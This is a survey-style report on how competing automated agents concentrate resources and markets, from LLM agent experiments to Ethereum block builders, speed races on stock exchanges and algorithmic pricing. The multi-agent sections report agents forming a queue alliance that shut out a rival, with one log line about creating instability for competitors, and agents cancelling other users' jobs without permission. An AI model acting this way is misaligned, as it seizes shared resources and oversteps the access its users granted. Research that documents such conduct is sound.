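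The researchers showed all nine agents a record of a successful request to the larger server. Four of the five models then sent nearly every job there, leaving the smaller server idle, and completed about six jobs. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs. If each agent had independently chosen the larger server with about 74% probability, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

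This waste did not favour any agent. A lottery decided which jobs an overcrowded server accepted, and each agent had only one job, so none could build on an early success. If the server had accepted jobs from premium accounts first, the same three standard accounts could have missed out every time. Overload can therefore lead to concentration without any change in how the agents behave.

Giving each agent a different random number, without explaining its purpose, helped two of the models. Completed jobs rose from 6.0 to 7.4 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.9 to 7.4 with Gemini. In a further test, giving all nine agents the same number helped much less with Gemini and made Sol's results worse. Two other models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, largely ignored the numbers and kept choosing the larger server.

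Giving agents more information about demand did not reliably help. In a version without a server failure, 16 GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received. All 16 chose the larger server, which rejected ten of them. Those ten all switched to the smaller server, and the eight still waiting after that all switched back. Showing remaining capacity worked better in the freight market, where shippers chose one after another.

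Crowding only wastes work when time is short. With *n* jobs, capacities of *a* and *b*, and *h* rounds left, the loss from sending every job to the server with capacity *a* is

$$\text{loss} = \min\{n,\,h(a+b)\} - \min\{n,\,ha\}$$

In the main test, the formula gives 8 − 6 = 2 jobs. With two rounds left, it gives 9 − 9 = 0, because the larger server can finish every job by itself. Claude Haiku 5.5's results matched the formula exactly.

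### Two agents that took all the cheap computing time

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat congestion from competing agents as a separate risk from monopolisation. To study monopolisation, they had three agents, A, B and C, queue in that order for one graphics processor. Each agent's job had a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150 each. Agents started with $180, just enough for the six-hour stage at the low price, and received $500 for completing that stage.

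An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue but could move one other agent to the front. Agent A used this option in four of six trials and never chose agent B. Agent C often moved A to the front in return. When such moves were free, A and C tended to take turns until the cheap hours ran out, and B could not finish its job.

The researchers had told the agents to maximise their own profit, not to form alliances. In its logs, A mentions "Creating an ally" and causing instability for competitors at no cost to itself. This is close to power-seeking, although favouring C also helped A complete its own task.

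The alliance completed two jobs and left B with nothing. If the agents had queued honestly, all three would have received the bonus, but none would have finished. Their six-hour stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and the remaining two would have been too short for anyone's four-hour stage. Running that stage at the high price would have cost $600, and each agent had only $500.

When each move cost $80, A helped C only once, and monopolisation became less common by the study's definition. But A was the only agent to finish, so the fee also cut completed jobs from two to one. Giving each agent a ten-hour slot would have allowed two jobs to finish without any alliances, and a lottery could have decided who missed out.

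### Teams that share a token budget

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent, the coordinator, that served everyone. In one set of 25 scenarios, between four and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a shared token budget that could not cover them all. The score was the value of completed work as a percentage of the best possible result:

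| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can message each other | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot communicate | 7% | 2% |

One of the scenarios shows why teams can do so badly. Four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. All the jobs started automatically and needed up to 15 hours. If nobody intervened, they would use up the budget after a little over five hours, with every job about a third done. Because the jobs were all-or-nothing, sharing the tokens evenly would waste the whole budget.

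Someone had to cancel jobs early, and agents often left this to others. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, so an agent that takes resources from others doesn't always harm the group.

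The researchers also used the Jain index to measure how evenly results were spread within the four-person teams. The index is the effective number of participants divided by the actual number, so it is 1 when all four users do equally well and 0.25 when only one achieves anything. Results were more even with Opus 5 than with Sonnet 5 or the GPT models.

An uneven split can be the right one. In the scenario above, one researcher needed 72 million tokens for tests that would inform a decision about a product launch, while another said her jobs could wait until Friday. Running all the launch tests gives one person 72% of the budget. This would be worrying if the same person got that share every night, but each run covered a single night, so the experiment cannot show whether an advantage would last.

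Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value and warned it against giving everyone an equal share, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. Ranking jobs by their stated importance works when users describe their needs honestly, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate, as the proportional rule does.

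### Larger models that spent more than they earned

A principal who can afford a larger model does not necessarily gain from it. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five agents with different models answered multiple-choice questions for 30 rounds. Every token they wrote used energy, and a correct answer earned 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on the question's difficulty. Agents that answered the same question correctly split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy shut down until another one donated some.

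The cost of a model call was

$$C = 0.015 \times T \times \sqrt{S}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the model's size in billions of parameters. When each agent tried to maximise its own energy, the three smaller models, with about 4 billion parameters, earned between 1.13 and 1.42 units for every unit they spent. They never shut down. The models with 8 and 9 billion parameters earned only 0.55 and 0.38, and both shut down in every run. With only three agents left, the HHI for energy was at least 3,333, and the survivors had the cheaper models.

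The larger models were charged 41–50% more energy per token than the smaller ones, but they used two to four times as much energy per round, so they must also have written more.

According to the paper's abstract, larger models spent more than they gained even when token prices did not depend on size, but the paper's results contradict this. In that version, the two larger models earned 1.74 and 1.51 units per unit spent, and no agent shut down. The larger models were still less efficient than the smaller ones, which earned between 2.13 and 2.76. Removing size-based pricing also halved the smaller models' token prices, which gave the society as a whole more energy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of charging larger models more.

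When Hansen and colleagues instead told the agents to maximise the group's total energy, the smaller models donated energy to restart the larger ones. This kept the larger models running for longer but made the smaller ones less efficient, and two of them shut down in some runs. No agent earned as much energy as it used.

The experiment shows that more expensive agents don't always pull ahead, but all five models were tiny by late-2026 standards, and each multiple-choice question had a fixed reward. Long reasoning may be worth its cost in a contest where the best answer receives the entire reward.

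### Auctions in which everyone starts with the same budget

Tomašev and colleagues base their proposal for equal-budget auctions on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work. Each user would get the same amount of a special currency, and their agents would use it to bid for computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

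In the earlier example, suppose the small, medium and large agents get 100 credits each and buy capacity at a single price. At 2.5 credits per unit, the small agent buys the 20 units it needs and keeps 50 credits. The other two spend all their credits and get 40 units each. The allocation is the same as under max-min fairness, but the small agent can save its remaining credits for a busier day, which gives agents a reason not to request capacity they don't need.

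The design is vulnerable to principals who open multiple accounts. If the large agent's principal opens a second account, the agent has 200 credits and gets 53.3 units, while the medium agent gets 26.7. With ten accounts, the large agent gets all 80 units it wants, leaving 10 for each of the others. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through an iris scan. This would stop software from creating fake users, but a firm could still pay people to open accounts on its behalf. The requirement also doesn't settle how many credits a company with 1,000 employees should get.

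Resale would also concentrate computing power, but the seller would be paid. If the medium agent's principal sells all 100 credits to the large agent's principal, the large agent gets 80 units and the medium one none. The seller receives money that it presumably values more than the computing power, so the equal budget works like a small basic income. Tomašev and colleagues want rules to keep exchange with ordinary money from undermining the currency's purpose. A ban on selling credits would be hard to enforce fully, because an agent could use its capacity to do paid work for someone else.

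Agents with equal budgets can still differ in skill. A better agent may bid at quieter times or get more done with the same capacity. It can't turn its extra earnings into more capacity if every agent receives a fresh, equal set of credits each month and none can buy more. If agents can buy credits, it can spend those earnings on more capacity, and its advantage can compound.

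## Trading bots in live markets: Ethereum and high-frequency trading

For years, bots have competed for real money on the Ethereum blockchain and on stock exchanges, and both markets are concentrated. One company assembled about half of all Ethereum blocks in May 2026, and six firms won 82% of the speed races on the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. Ethereum is the better place to look for drift toward concentration, because its market for assembling blocks had no dominant company in late 2022 but had two by 2024.

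### How bots and builders put a block together

Ethereum is a public ledger of transactions in the cryptocurrency ether (ETH) and other digital tokens. Every 12 seconds it grows by one block, an ordered list of transactions. The order can determine who makes money. If a token costs $100 on one blockchain exchange and $103 on another, the trader whose transaction is first to buy on one and sell on the other earns the difference, and that trade closes the price gap before the next transaction runs. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order.

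Most blocks come about in four steps:

1. Users send transactions to the mempool, a public waiting area, or privately to builders or services that keep them out of public view.
2. Searchers, which are bots that look for profitable trades, watch the mempool and market prices. A searcher packs its trades into a bundle and sends it to one or more builders, with a payment for including it.
3. Builders combine bundles and other transactions into the most valuable block they can, and bid to have it added to the chain. They can keep raising their bids until the auction ends. Intermediaries called relays check the blocks and hide their contents until someone has accepted a bid.
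4. Ethereum randomly picks a proposer from the people and companies that have each deposited 32 ETH as security. The proposer normally accepts the highest bid. The winning builder collects the payments in its block and keeps whatever is left after paying its bid.

*Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 92.5% of blocks came from this auction process in December 2025. Ethereum adopted it to protect small proposers. Finding MEV takes capital and sophisticated software, and the auction lets a proposer with neither collect much of the value. The specialised work and the concentration have both moved to the builders.

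### Concentration among builders

Zhang and colleagues report that no builder had more than 20% of blocks in late 2022, and that two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, had 87.7% between them in September 2024. Later and intermediate figures come from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Private Order Flows and Builder Bidding Dynamics*, from *No Place to Hide* (2026), and from Sarenche and Liu (2026), in *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets*. The limits on the HHI in the last two columns follow from the shares:

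| Period | Largest shares of blocks | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | No builder above 20% | At most 2,000 | At least 5 |
| March 2024 | Beaverbuild 50.5%, Titan 22.6%, rsync-builder 13.6% | At least 3,245 | At most 3.1 |
| September 2024 | Titan and Beaverbuild 87.7% together | At least 3,846 | At most 2.6 |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | Titan 47.7%, BuilderNet 24.5%, Quasar 15.0% | At least 3,100 | At most 3.2 |
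| May 2026 | Titan about 50% | At least 2,500 | At most 4 |

The counts don't all cover the same set of blocks, so small differences between rows mean little, but the rise after 2022 is far too large to be explained by that. The miners who assembled blocks until Ethereum changed its system in September 2022 had an HHI of 1,245 in their last month. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025) calculates an HHI of 3,186 for January 2024 to April 2025.

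The market stayed concentrated, but the leader changed. Beaverbuild built half of all blocks in March 2024, and two years later Titan did. In between, Beaverbuild, Flashbots and Nethermind launched BuilderNet, whose operators share transactions and don't bid against each other, so the table counts it as one builder. Counting its three operators separately would lower the HHI for that winter to about 2,750.

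Quasar built 15% of blocks that winter, although it was not among the ten largest builders in March 2024 or in Mizrach and Yoshida's longer count. Unless it is an older builder under a new name, a newcomer can still gain a substantial share. That is harder to explain if entry is as difficult as Zhang and colleagues believe, who call centralisation an inevitable outcome of the system's design.

A builder's share of blocks can also differ a lot from its share of profits. In March 2024, Beaverbuild kept about 14% of the value of its blocks, Titan 8% and rsync-builder 28%. Rsync-builder built 40% fewer blocks than Titan but earned about twice as much, assuming the two builders' blocks were equally valuable on average.

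### Why winners attract more transactions

All builders see the same mempool, so a builder gains an edge mainly from transactions that its rivals don't have. Wang and colleagues found that private transactions made up 12% of transactions in a sample from early 2024 but 54.59% of the value of blocks.

Suppose the public transactions are worth $100 to any builder, and a searcher has a bundle that pays $30. If the searcher sends it to every builder, they can all bid up to $130, and competition passes nearly all of the money to the proposer. If the searcher sends it only to builder A, nobody else can bid more than $100. Builder A wins with $101 and has $29 left to split with the searcher. *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* (Yang, Nayak and Zhang, 2024) points out that exclusive deals therefore benefit the builder and the searcher at the proposer's expense. It estimates that proposers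 lost between 5.6% and 11.5% of their potential revenue because builders had unequal access to valuable transactions, and between 0.5% and 1.7% because builders bid weakly against each other. This market therefore became concentrated without much sign of collusion.

An exclusive deal is worth more with a builder that wins often, because a bundle earns nothing if its builder loses. A builder that wins more blocks therefore attracts more exclusive transactions, which make its next blocks more valuable and help it win again.

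The history of rsync-builder fits this account. When it entered the market in 2023, it received almost no private bundles. Within five months it was one of the three largest builders and was receiving more than 15,000 bundles a week. That number fell when its market share later declined. Wang and colleagues attribute its rise to heavy subsidies, which suggests that a newcomer could break into the loop only by spending money.

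The same researchers built a model with two builders, in which some private transactions move to whichever builder won the last block. They proved that one builder's chance of winning eventually goes to 1 and the other's to 0. In their simulations, a builder that started with 60% of the private transactions had all of them after roughly 3,200 to 4,000 blocks. That would take 11 to 13 hours on Ethereum, but the real market has run for four years without a complete monopoly. The model is therefore useful for predicting the direction of the feedback but of little use for estimating its speed.

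It also suggests a reason why no single builder took over the real market. If some searchers have a fixed partnership with the weaker builder, the stronger one can't take everything. Those searchers would earn more, however, if they worked with the stronger builder.

### How much the leaders depended on exclusive transactions

Exclusivity is hard to measure because a builder that makes half of all blocks will include about half of all transactions anyway. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared how each flow's payments were split among builders with the builders' overall market shares. They defined a flow as all the transactions that call the same program on Ethereum. A flow that pays only one builder scores over four times as high on their measure when that builder makes 5% of blocks as when it makes 50%. They then gave more weight to flows that paid more and added up the weekly scores.

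Researchers classified 75 of the 164,249 flows between September 2023 and August 2025 as exclusive. These 75 flows produced 70.53% of builders' revenue from trading, and earlier research had missed 68 of them.

The 71% figure partly reflects the method, which gives larger flows more weight and so is more likely to label a flow exclusive if it earns a lot. The main public gateway to the exchange Uniswap scored just above the cut-off, and the researchers had to remove it by hand. Still, the method is unlikely to account fully for the finding that a few dozen flows with strong preferences brought in most of the money.

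Zhang and colleagues divide the market's history into four periods. At first, builders gained an advantage from owning relays or working closely with proposers. During most of 2023 they competed on better software, but rivals could study the finished blocks and copy any improvement. Market leaders changed often in these two periods. Concentration rose sharply from October 2023, when the main advantage became exclusive flows, which depend on private agreements that rivals could not copy from the blockchain.

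In the fourth period, from October 2024, Titan's and Beaverbuild's daily market shares no longer moved closely with their income from exclusive flows. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the leaders no longer needed a steady income from these flows because searchers now preferred established builders. Small builders' experience supports part of this conclusion. For example, "I can haz block?" received 97.4% of the payments from a flow worth over 5,700 ETH but did not grow.

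The evidence that the leaders had become independent is weaker. Suppose a builder's exclusive income varies between $80,000 and $120,000 a day, and $50,000 would be enough to keep its market share. These daily changes would show no correlation with its share, even though losing all of this income would ruin the builder. Beaverbuild's case came close to testing the effect of such a loss in 2025, when its flows moved to BuilderNet. Its exclusive income and market share fell together.

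### Equal speed and access in a simulated auction

*From Competition to Centralization* (Wu, Thiery and colleagues, 2024) helps to separate the possible causes by simulating auctions among ten builders, with transaction values based on 75 days of Ethereum data. Every builder bid the full value of the public transactions plus some fraction of the value of its private ones. The researchers ran 1,000 auctions for each combination of cautious, moderate and aggressive bidding, then worked out which strategies would survive if builders kept switching to whichever strategy earned more.

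When all ten were equally fast and equally likely to receive private transactions, they all bid aggressively and each won 10% of blocks. They would have earned more if they had all bid cautiously, but any one of them could then have won far more often by raising its bid.

Speed differences had little effect on concentration. The researchers made five builders up to 200 milliseconds slower than the others, about the real gap between the faster and slower halves of the top ten. The fast builders won more often, but the HHI stayed below 1,500.

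Unequal access had a much larger effect. Five builders had a 30% chance of receiving each private flow, while the chance for the other five rose in steps to 100%. As the gap widened, the better-connected builders dominated the auctions while bidding a smaller share of their private transactions' value.

This is good evidence that access matters more than speed on Ethereum, but the model can't produce the concentration seen in practice. It divides each group's wins equally among five builders, so its HHI can never exceed 2,000, the value for five equal firms. It also holds each builder's access constant, which leaves out the feedback from winning to access. That feedback could explain how a group of well-connected builders shrinks to one or two.

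Speed could matter more under Ethereum's planned Glamsterdam upgrade, which lets proposers deal with builders more directly. In a model with one fast and one slow builder, *From PBS to ePBS* (2026) finds that the slow builder lowers its opening bid because it expects the fast one to respond. The fast builder then pays less to win, and sometimes wins blocks that were worth more to the slow one.

### Concentration among searchers

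Searchers resemble the AI agents in the earlier experiments more than builders do, because each searcher is a bot looking for trades. Their market is also concentrated, at least for some kinds of trade. Sarenche and Liu cite a 2024 study in which Heimbach and colleagues examined arbitrage between Ethereum's own exchanges and centralised ones such as Binance. Eleven searchers accounted for over 80% of the volume the study identified, and the top two accounted for 49.2%.

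This kind of arbitrage is hard to enter because a searcher needs money on both exchanges, and the price may move before it completes the second half of the trade. Arbitrage within a single block carries almost no such risk, because either all of its trades go through or none do.

Sarenche and Liu analysed 577,264 arbitrage transactions of the second kind from 2023, made by 855 contracts (programs on Ethereum through which searchers trade). The contracts made $8.88 million in profit on $37.79 million in revenue. Eleven high-volume contracts earned about 45% of the profit. One searcher may own several contracts, so profit is probably more concentrated among owners than among contracts.

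When many bots chased the same trades, they lost most of their revenue to competition. The most profitable high-volume contracts typically kept 18% of their revenue, while the least profitable kept 1%. Contracts that specialised in rare, lucrative trades kept far more, and the best of them kept a median of 71%. As with crowded strategies in the mathematical models, a bot can process a large share of trades and pass most of the gains on to someone else.

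The two levels of concentration reinforce each other. According to Zhang and colleagues, nine exclusive flows brought in 71% of what builders earned from arbitrage with outside markets, and all nine went to leading builders. A builder that signs up one top searcher therefore gains a large part of that business.

### Deliberate deals and unintended feedback

The bots' owners arranged these partnerships. The bots themselves are specialised programs that search for price gaps or pack blocks. Yang and colleagues identified five transaction suppliers so important that, for more than two weeks, the winning builder would have lost most auctions without them. Two shared their transactions with every builder they considered reputable, but in 2024 the other three began sending theirs almost exclusively to top builders. Titan and Beaverbuild made a loss on many of their blocks. Zhang and colleagues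 interpret this as a way to keep winning often, though payments outside the blockchain could also explain it.

Ethereum is poor evidence that agents would concentrate a market while doing their jobs, because the companies involved wanted market share and paid for it. It also doesn't show what LLM agents would do, since a general-purpose agent might negotiate partnerships that a trading bot can't, or miss ones that a human owner would notice.

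Some of the feedback occurs even when searchers only want to get their trades done. A searcher that sent its bundle to every builder would get into the next block whichever builder won, and would give no builder an edge. Many don't, partly because a builder can read the bundle and could steal the trade. Wu and colleagues consider this lack of a safe way to share transactions a major reason for exclusive deals. A searcher that trusts only one or two builders will sensibly choose ones that win often, which helps the leaders.

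The same could happen in a market of LLM agents if sellers gave their best offers only to the platform with the most shoppers. Whether they would depends on how easily they could make the same offer everywhere without losing control of it.

### A reward-sharing auction and the problem of duplicates

Searchers compete in winner-take-all auctions, which magnify small differences between them. If searcher A can make $100 from a price gap and searcher B can make $99, A can always outbid B, so B earns nothing whenever both find the same gap. Sarenche and Liu show that if a small group of searchers is clearly better and almost always present, the effective number of rewarded searchers falls to the size of that group, however many others take part.

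One suggested auction design still carries out the best trade but also pays other searchers that found the same opportunity. The payments follow the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint gain. Each participant receives the average amount that its arrival adds across all possible orders of arrival. The proposer gets a large share because no trade can happen without it.

Suppose three searchers find the same $120 trade and are equally good at carrying it out. Each receives $10 and the proposer receives $90. If one searcher submits a second copy under another name, the auction counts four searchers and pays $6 for each submission. That searcher then receives $12, and the other two receive $6 each. This is a Sybil attack, in which one participant pretends to be several. It is similar to the earlier example in which a large agent opened two accounts to get more computing power under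 max-min fairness. If all three searchers submit two copies, each receives only $5.71, and the proposer gets the rest.

Winner-take-all auctions don't have this problem, because a copy can't beat the original. Pan and colleagues proved that if an auction treats bidders symmetrically, wastes nothing, rewards honest bids and never lets anyone gain from duplicates, it must be a second-price auction, in which one bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

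Sarenche and Liu get around this by accepting some waste and by making duplicates unprofitable on average rather than in every case. Their auction cuts searchers' pay as the number of submissions rises and permanently destroys, or "burns", the difference. In the $120 example, a cut of one sixth for every submission after the first is just enough to remove the gain from duplicates. An honest searcher then gets $6.94, and so does one who submits a second copy. The auction also rejects submissions below a minimum value, and pays only the best searcher if there are too many.

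In a simulated market of 20 searchers with one clear leader, the effective number of rewarded searchers was 1.04 under winner-take-all rules and 3.78 with reward sharing. But at that reward-sharing setting, each additional submission cut searchers' pay by about 28%, so with six submissions they would lose roughly 80% of what they would otherwise have shared.

The model also showed smaller benefits when fitted to the 2023 data. The effective number rose from 9.1 to 11.1 for rare, lucrative trades and from 79.5 to 84.1 for high-volume ones. These figures count each contract as a separate searcher and exclude losing bids, which are not in the data. The auction might help more if a few owners control many of the contracts.

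### Speed races on stock exchanges

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so some profits go to whoever is fastest. If a trader is offering shares at £10.00 when news makes them worth £10.05, the trader rushes to cancel the offer while other firms' bots rush to buy at the old price. Everyone has the same information, so the outcome depends on whose message reaches the exchange first. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

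Such races are hard to see in ordinary market data, which record completed trades and changes to standing offers but omit failed attempts. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include orders and cancellations that arrived too late to succeed. Races show up in these records when several firms go for the same offer almost simultaneously and some fail. The data contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, according to a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

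The researchers found about one race per minute per stock among the 100 largest companies. Races accounted for around 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, but the researchers estimate that races on stock markets worldwide are worth about $5 billion a year.

The top three firms won about 55% of races and the top six won 82%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for race wins is therefore at least about 1,250, which is at least as concentrated as if eight firms had split the wins equally. The same six firms accounted for 87% of losses, so they seem to have won so many races mainly because they entered so many.

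The leaders' gains came largely from firms outside their group. The top six firms accounted for about 80% of trading against outdated prices but supplied only 42% of the offers that racers took. The UK financial regulator's *occasional paper 50 addendum* reports that the most common type of race trade, at 34.3% of race volume, was one of the fastest firms trading against someone outside the top six.

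High-frequency traders that are faster than their rivals also make significantly higher profits across their whole business, according to a 2019 study of Swedish data by Baron and others, cited by Aquilina and colleagues. This advantage can last, but only while a firm keeps matching its rivals' spending on microwave links, specialised hardware and computers beside the exchange.

These firms deliberately bought speed, just as Ethereum's builders pursued exclusive deals. The London data cover only nine weeks, so they show which firms were winning at the time but not whether the leaders' share was growing.

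### Batch auctions

A frequent batch auction removes the reward for being slightly faster, much as a common deadline for offers would among LLM shopping agents. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, treats them as simultaneous, and trades them all at a single price. In the example above, several bots would have to outbid each other for the shares still offered at £10.00. This would push the price towards £10.05, so the seller would get most of the gain that the fastest bot now takes.

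Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would make trading about 17% cheaper for investors, because firms that post offers would no longer need to charge for the risk of being too slow. According to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), Wah and Wellman found that collecting orders can also match buyers and sellers better.

The main drawback of batch auctions is delay. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, stresses that no new prices can form between auctions and that even the most urgent traders have to wait. She also reports an earlier simulation of her own, with 20,000 traders, in which total benefits were 52% higher on a continuous exchange than with batch auctions. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) adds that traders are uncertain whether their orders will go through.

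Taiwan provides the best real-world comparison because its stock exchange used batch auctions for years. Between 2010 and 2014, it shortened the auction interval from 25 seconds to 5. Aldridge reports that overall market quality improved, but the effects on price efficiency were mixed. After the exchange switched to continuous trading in 2020, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

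That last result matters most for concentration because it suggests that batching had been holding back the fastest traders. The efficiency results are a weaker argument against the proposal, because five seconds is very long compared with a race that firms win by millionths of a second. Batches of a hundredth of a second could prevent most of these races, and traders would wait only half that time on average.

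Europe also has many batch auctions, but they show little about what would happen if batching replaced continuous trading. The EU's markets regulator found in 2019 that 99.9% of orders in these auctions were tied to prices from elsewhere. About 80% traded at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on continuous exchanges.

Ethereum also collects transactions for 12 seconds at a time, yet its builders are more concentrated than the London racers were. Aldridge points out that a builder controls each batch and decides the order of its transactions. The transactions don't all execute at one price, so being first in the batch is still valuable. Batching protects slower traders only if nobody can sell or exploit the order within the batch.

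Platforms can instead openly sell the right to go first. Arbitrum, a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, introduced an auction for this called Timeboost. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) found that traders then sent fewer redundant transactions and the platform's revenue rose, compared with similar networks. The auction reduces the waste from racing but may not spread the profits, because the same firm could win every time.

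## Pricing software in real markets and the response of competition law

Pricing software appears to have raised prices in at least two real markets, German fuel and American apartments. Studies of these markets mainly measure prices and profit margins, so they give little evidence on whether business moved to fewer firms. Competition law can do little about either outcome when nobody planned it.

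### German fuel stations

Fuel stations in Germany must report every price change within a minute, and the prices are public. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study the effects of AI pricing software, which became widely available to stations in 2017.

The records don't show which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, lists the four measures they used: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed sharply within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most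 of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because well-run stations might be both more likely to buy the software and better at raising their margins without it. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. Headquarters can subsidise new technology and train staff to use it, and its decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station. The method would still fail if brands introduced the software together with some other change that raised margins. Shell's 2015 promise to match competitors' prices could have been such a change, but leaving out Shell stations made no real difference to the results.

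An earlier version of the paper, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), gives detailed results. The ranges in the table follow from its standard errors:

| What happened | Change in average margin (cents per litre) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A station with no rival in its postcode adopted | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| A station with rivals adopted | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| One station in a two-station market adopted | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
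| Both stations in a two-station market adopted | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The average margin in two-station markets without the software was about 8.4 cents, so an increase of 3.2 cents is 38%. Clark and Ershov report an increase of almost 40% for markets of two or three stations where every station adopted the software. Other accounts of the study give lower figures, such as 28% in the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

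The comparison with monopoly stations is weaker than it looks, at least in the 2021 version, because the first two ranges in the table overlap. The two-station markets are better evidence that the software reduced competition, although both stations had adopted it in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 of these markets.

The stations' behaviour also fits tacit collusion. After both had adopted the software, they became 18 percentage points more likely to answer a rival's price cut with their own within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Before adoption, the station that usually charged more undercut the other on about 10% of days. Afterwards, it almost never did. Most of the increase in margins came at least a year after adoption. If the software had just been bad at competing, margins would more likely have jumped at once and then fallen as it learned.

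People can prevent such results by interfering. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could let an algorithm set their prices. Many did, but the experiment found only limited evidence that this helped them collude, partly because participants overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices. Fuel retailers may interfere less. One software company says that 80–90% of station owners keep its default settings.

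Assad and colleagues provide good evidence that pricing software can soften competition, but they don't show that it concentrates markets. They did not measure market shares because they had no data on how much fuel each station sold. The price gap between two adopting stations barely changed, so sales probably didn't shift much from one to the other. They also didn't study whether the software drove stations out of business, and only checked that their results held in markets where the number of stations stayed the same.

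### Rent-setting software

In the strongest later field study, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) examined US apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. They used sources such as press releases and industry surveys to identify which companies used pricing software and which product each one used. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data and all of the 20 largest management companies used such software.

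The software could raise rents by helping landlords respond faster to demand, or by recommending rents that maximise the combined profit of its users. Recessions help to separate these effects, because responding faster to falling demand means charging lower rents. From 2008 to 2010, users of the software charged lower rents than similar buildings and filled more apartments. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents than similar buildings and filled fewer apartments.

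Calder-Wang and Kim also found evidence of coordination. Landlords who used a pricing product charged higher rents and had more empty apartments in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same product. The spread of a competing product had no significant effect. They then modelled renters' choices in ten cities and found that, among users of the same product, maximising joint profit explained rents better than each landlord maximising its own profit. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products.

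The paper estimates that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million apartments. That comes to about $1.26 billion a year, though the paper gives a total of about $1.5 billion.

This is moderate evidence, because the researchers inferred coordination from rents and a demand model without seeing the algorithms. Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue that whether algorithmic pricing raised rents is still unsettled.

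### A common supplier and independent algorithms

A common supplier of pricing software can coordinate prices without the learning that independent algorithms need. Suppose a landlord has 100 tenants who each pay $1,500 a month, and ten would leave if the rent rose by $100. Each month, the landlord would gain $9,000 from the tenants who stay and lose $15,000 from those who leave. But if six of the ten move into empty $1,500 apartments owned by another customer of the same software company, the second landlord gains $9,000 a month. The increase then costs the first landlord $6,000 a month but raises the two landlords' combined revenue by $3,000.

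A supplier that advises both landlords could work out directly that high prices are profitable, especially if both share their private data. Economists call this "hub-and-spoke" collusion, with the supplier as the hub. Independent algorithms have to learn it by trial and error, usually by reacting to each other's public prices. Nobody knows which of these happened at German fuel stations, because the researchers couldn't see whether neighbouring stations used the same software. Clark and Ershov therefore want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software.

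The software market can also become concentrated. Until 2017, two products with similar shares dominated rent-setting in the US. RealPage, which owned one, then bought the other, giving it more than 95% of users. The HHI for software suppliers rose from at most about 5,000 to more than 9,000, while apartment ownership remained far less concentrated. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect of the purchase on rents, but according to RealPage the two products kept separate databases.

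### The RealPage case

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers in late 2022. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to its case in January 2025. According to the department's complaint, as summarised by the University of Florida, RealPage's recommendations drew on private data from competing landlords, including the final rent of each apartment, discounts and rental applications.

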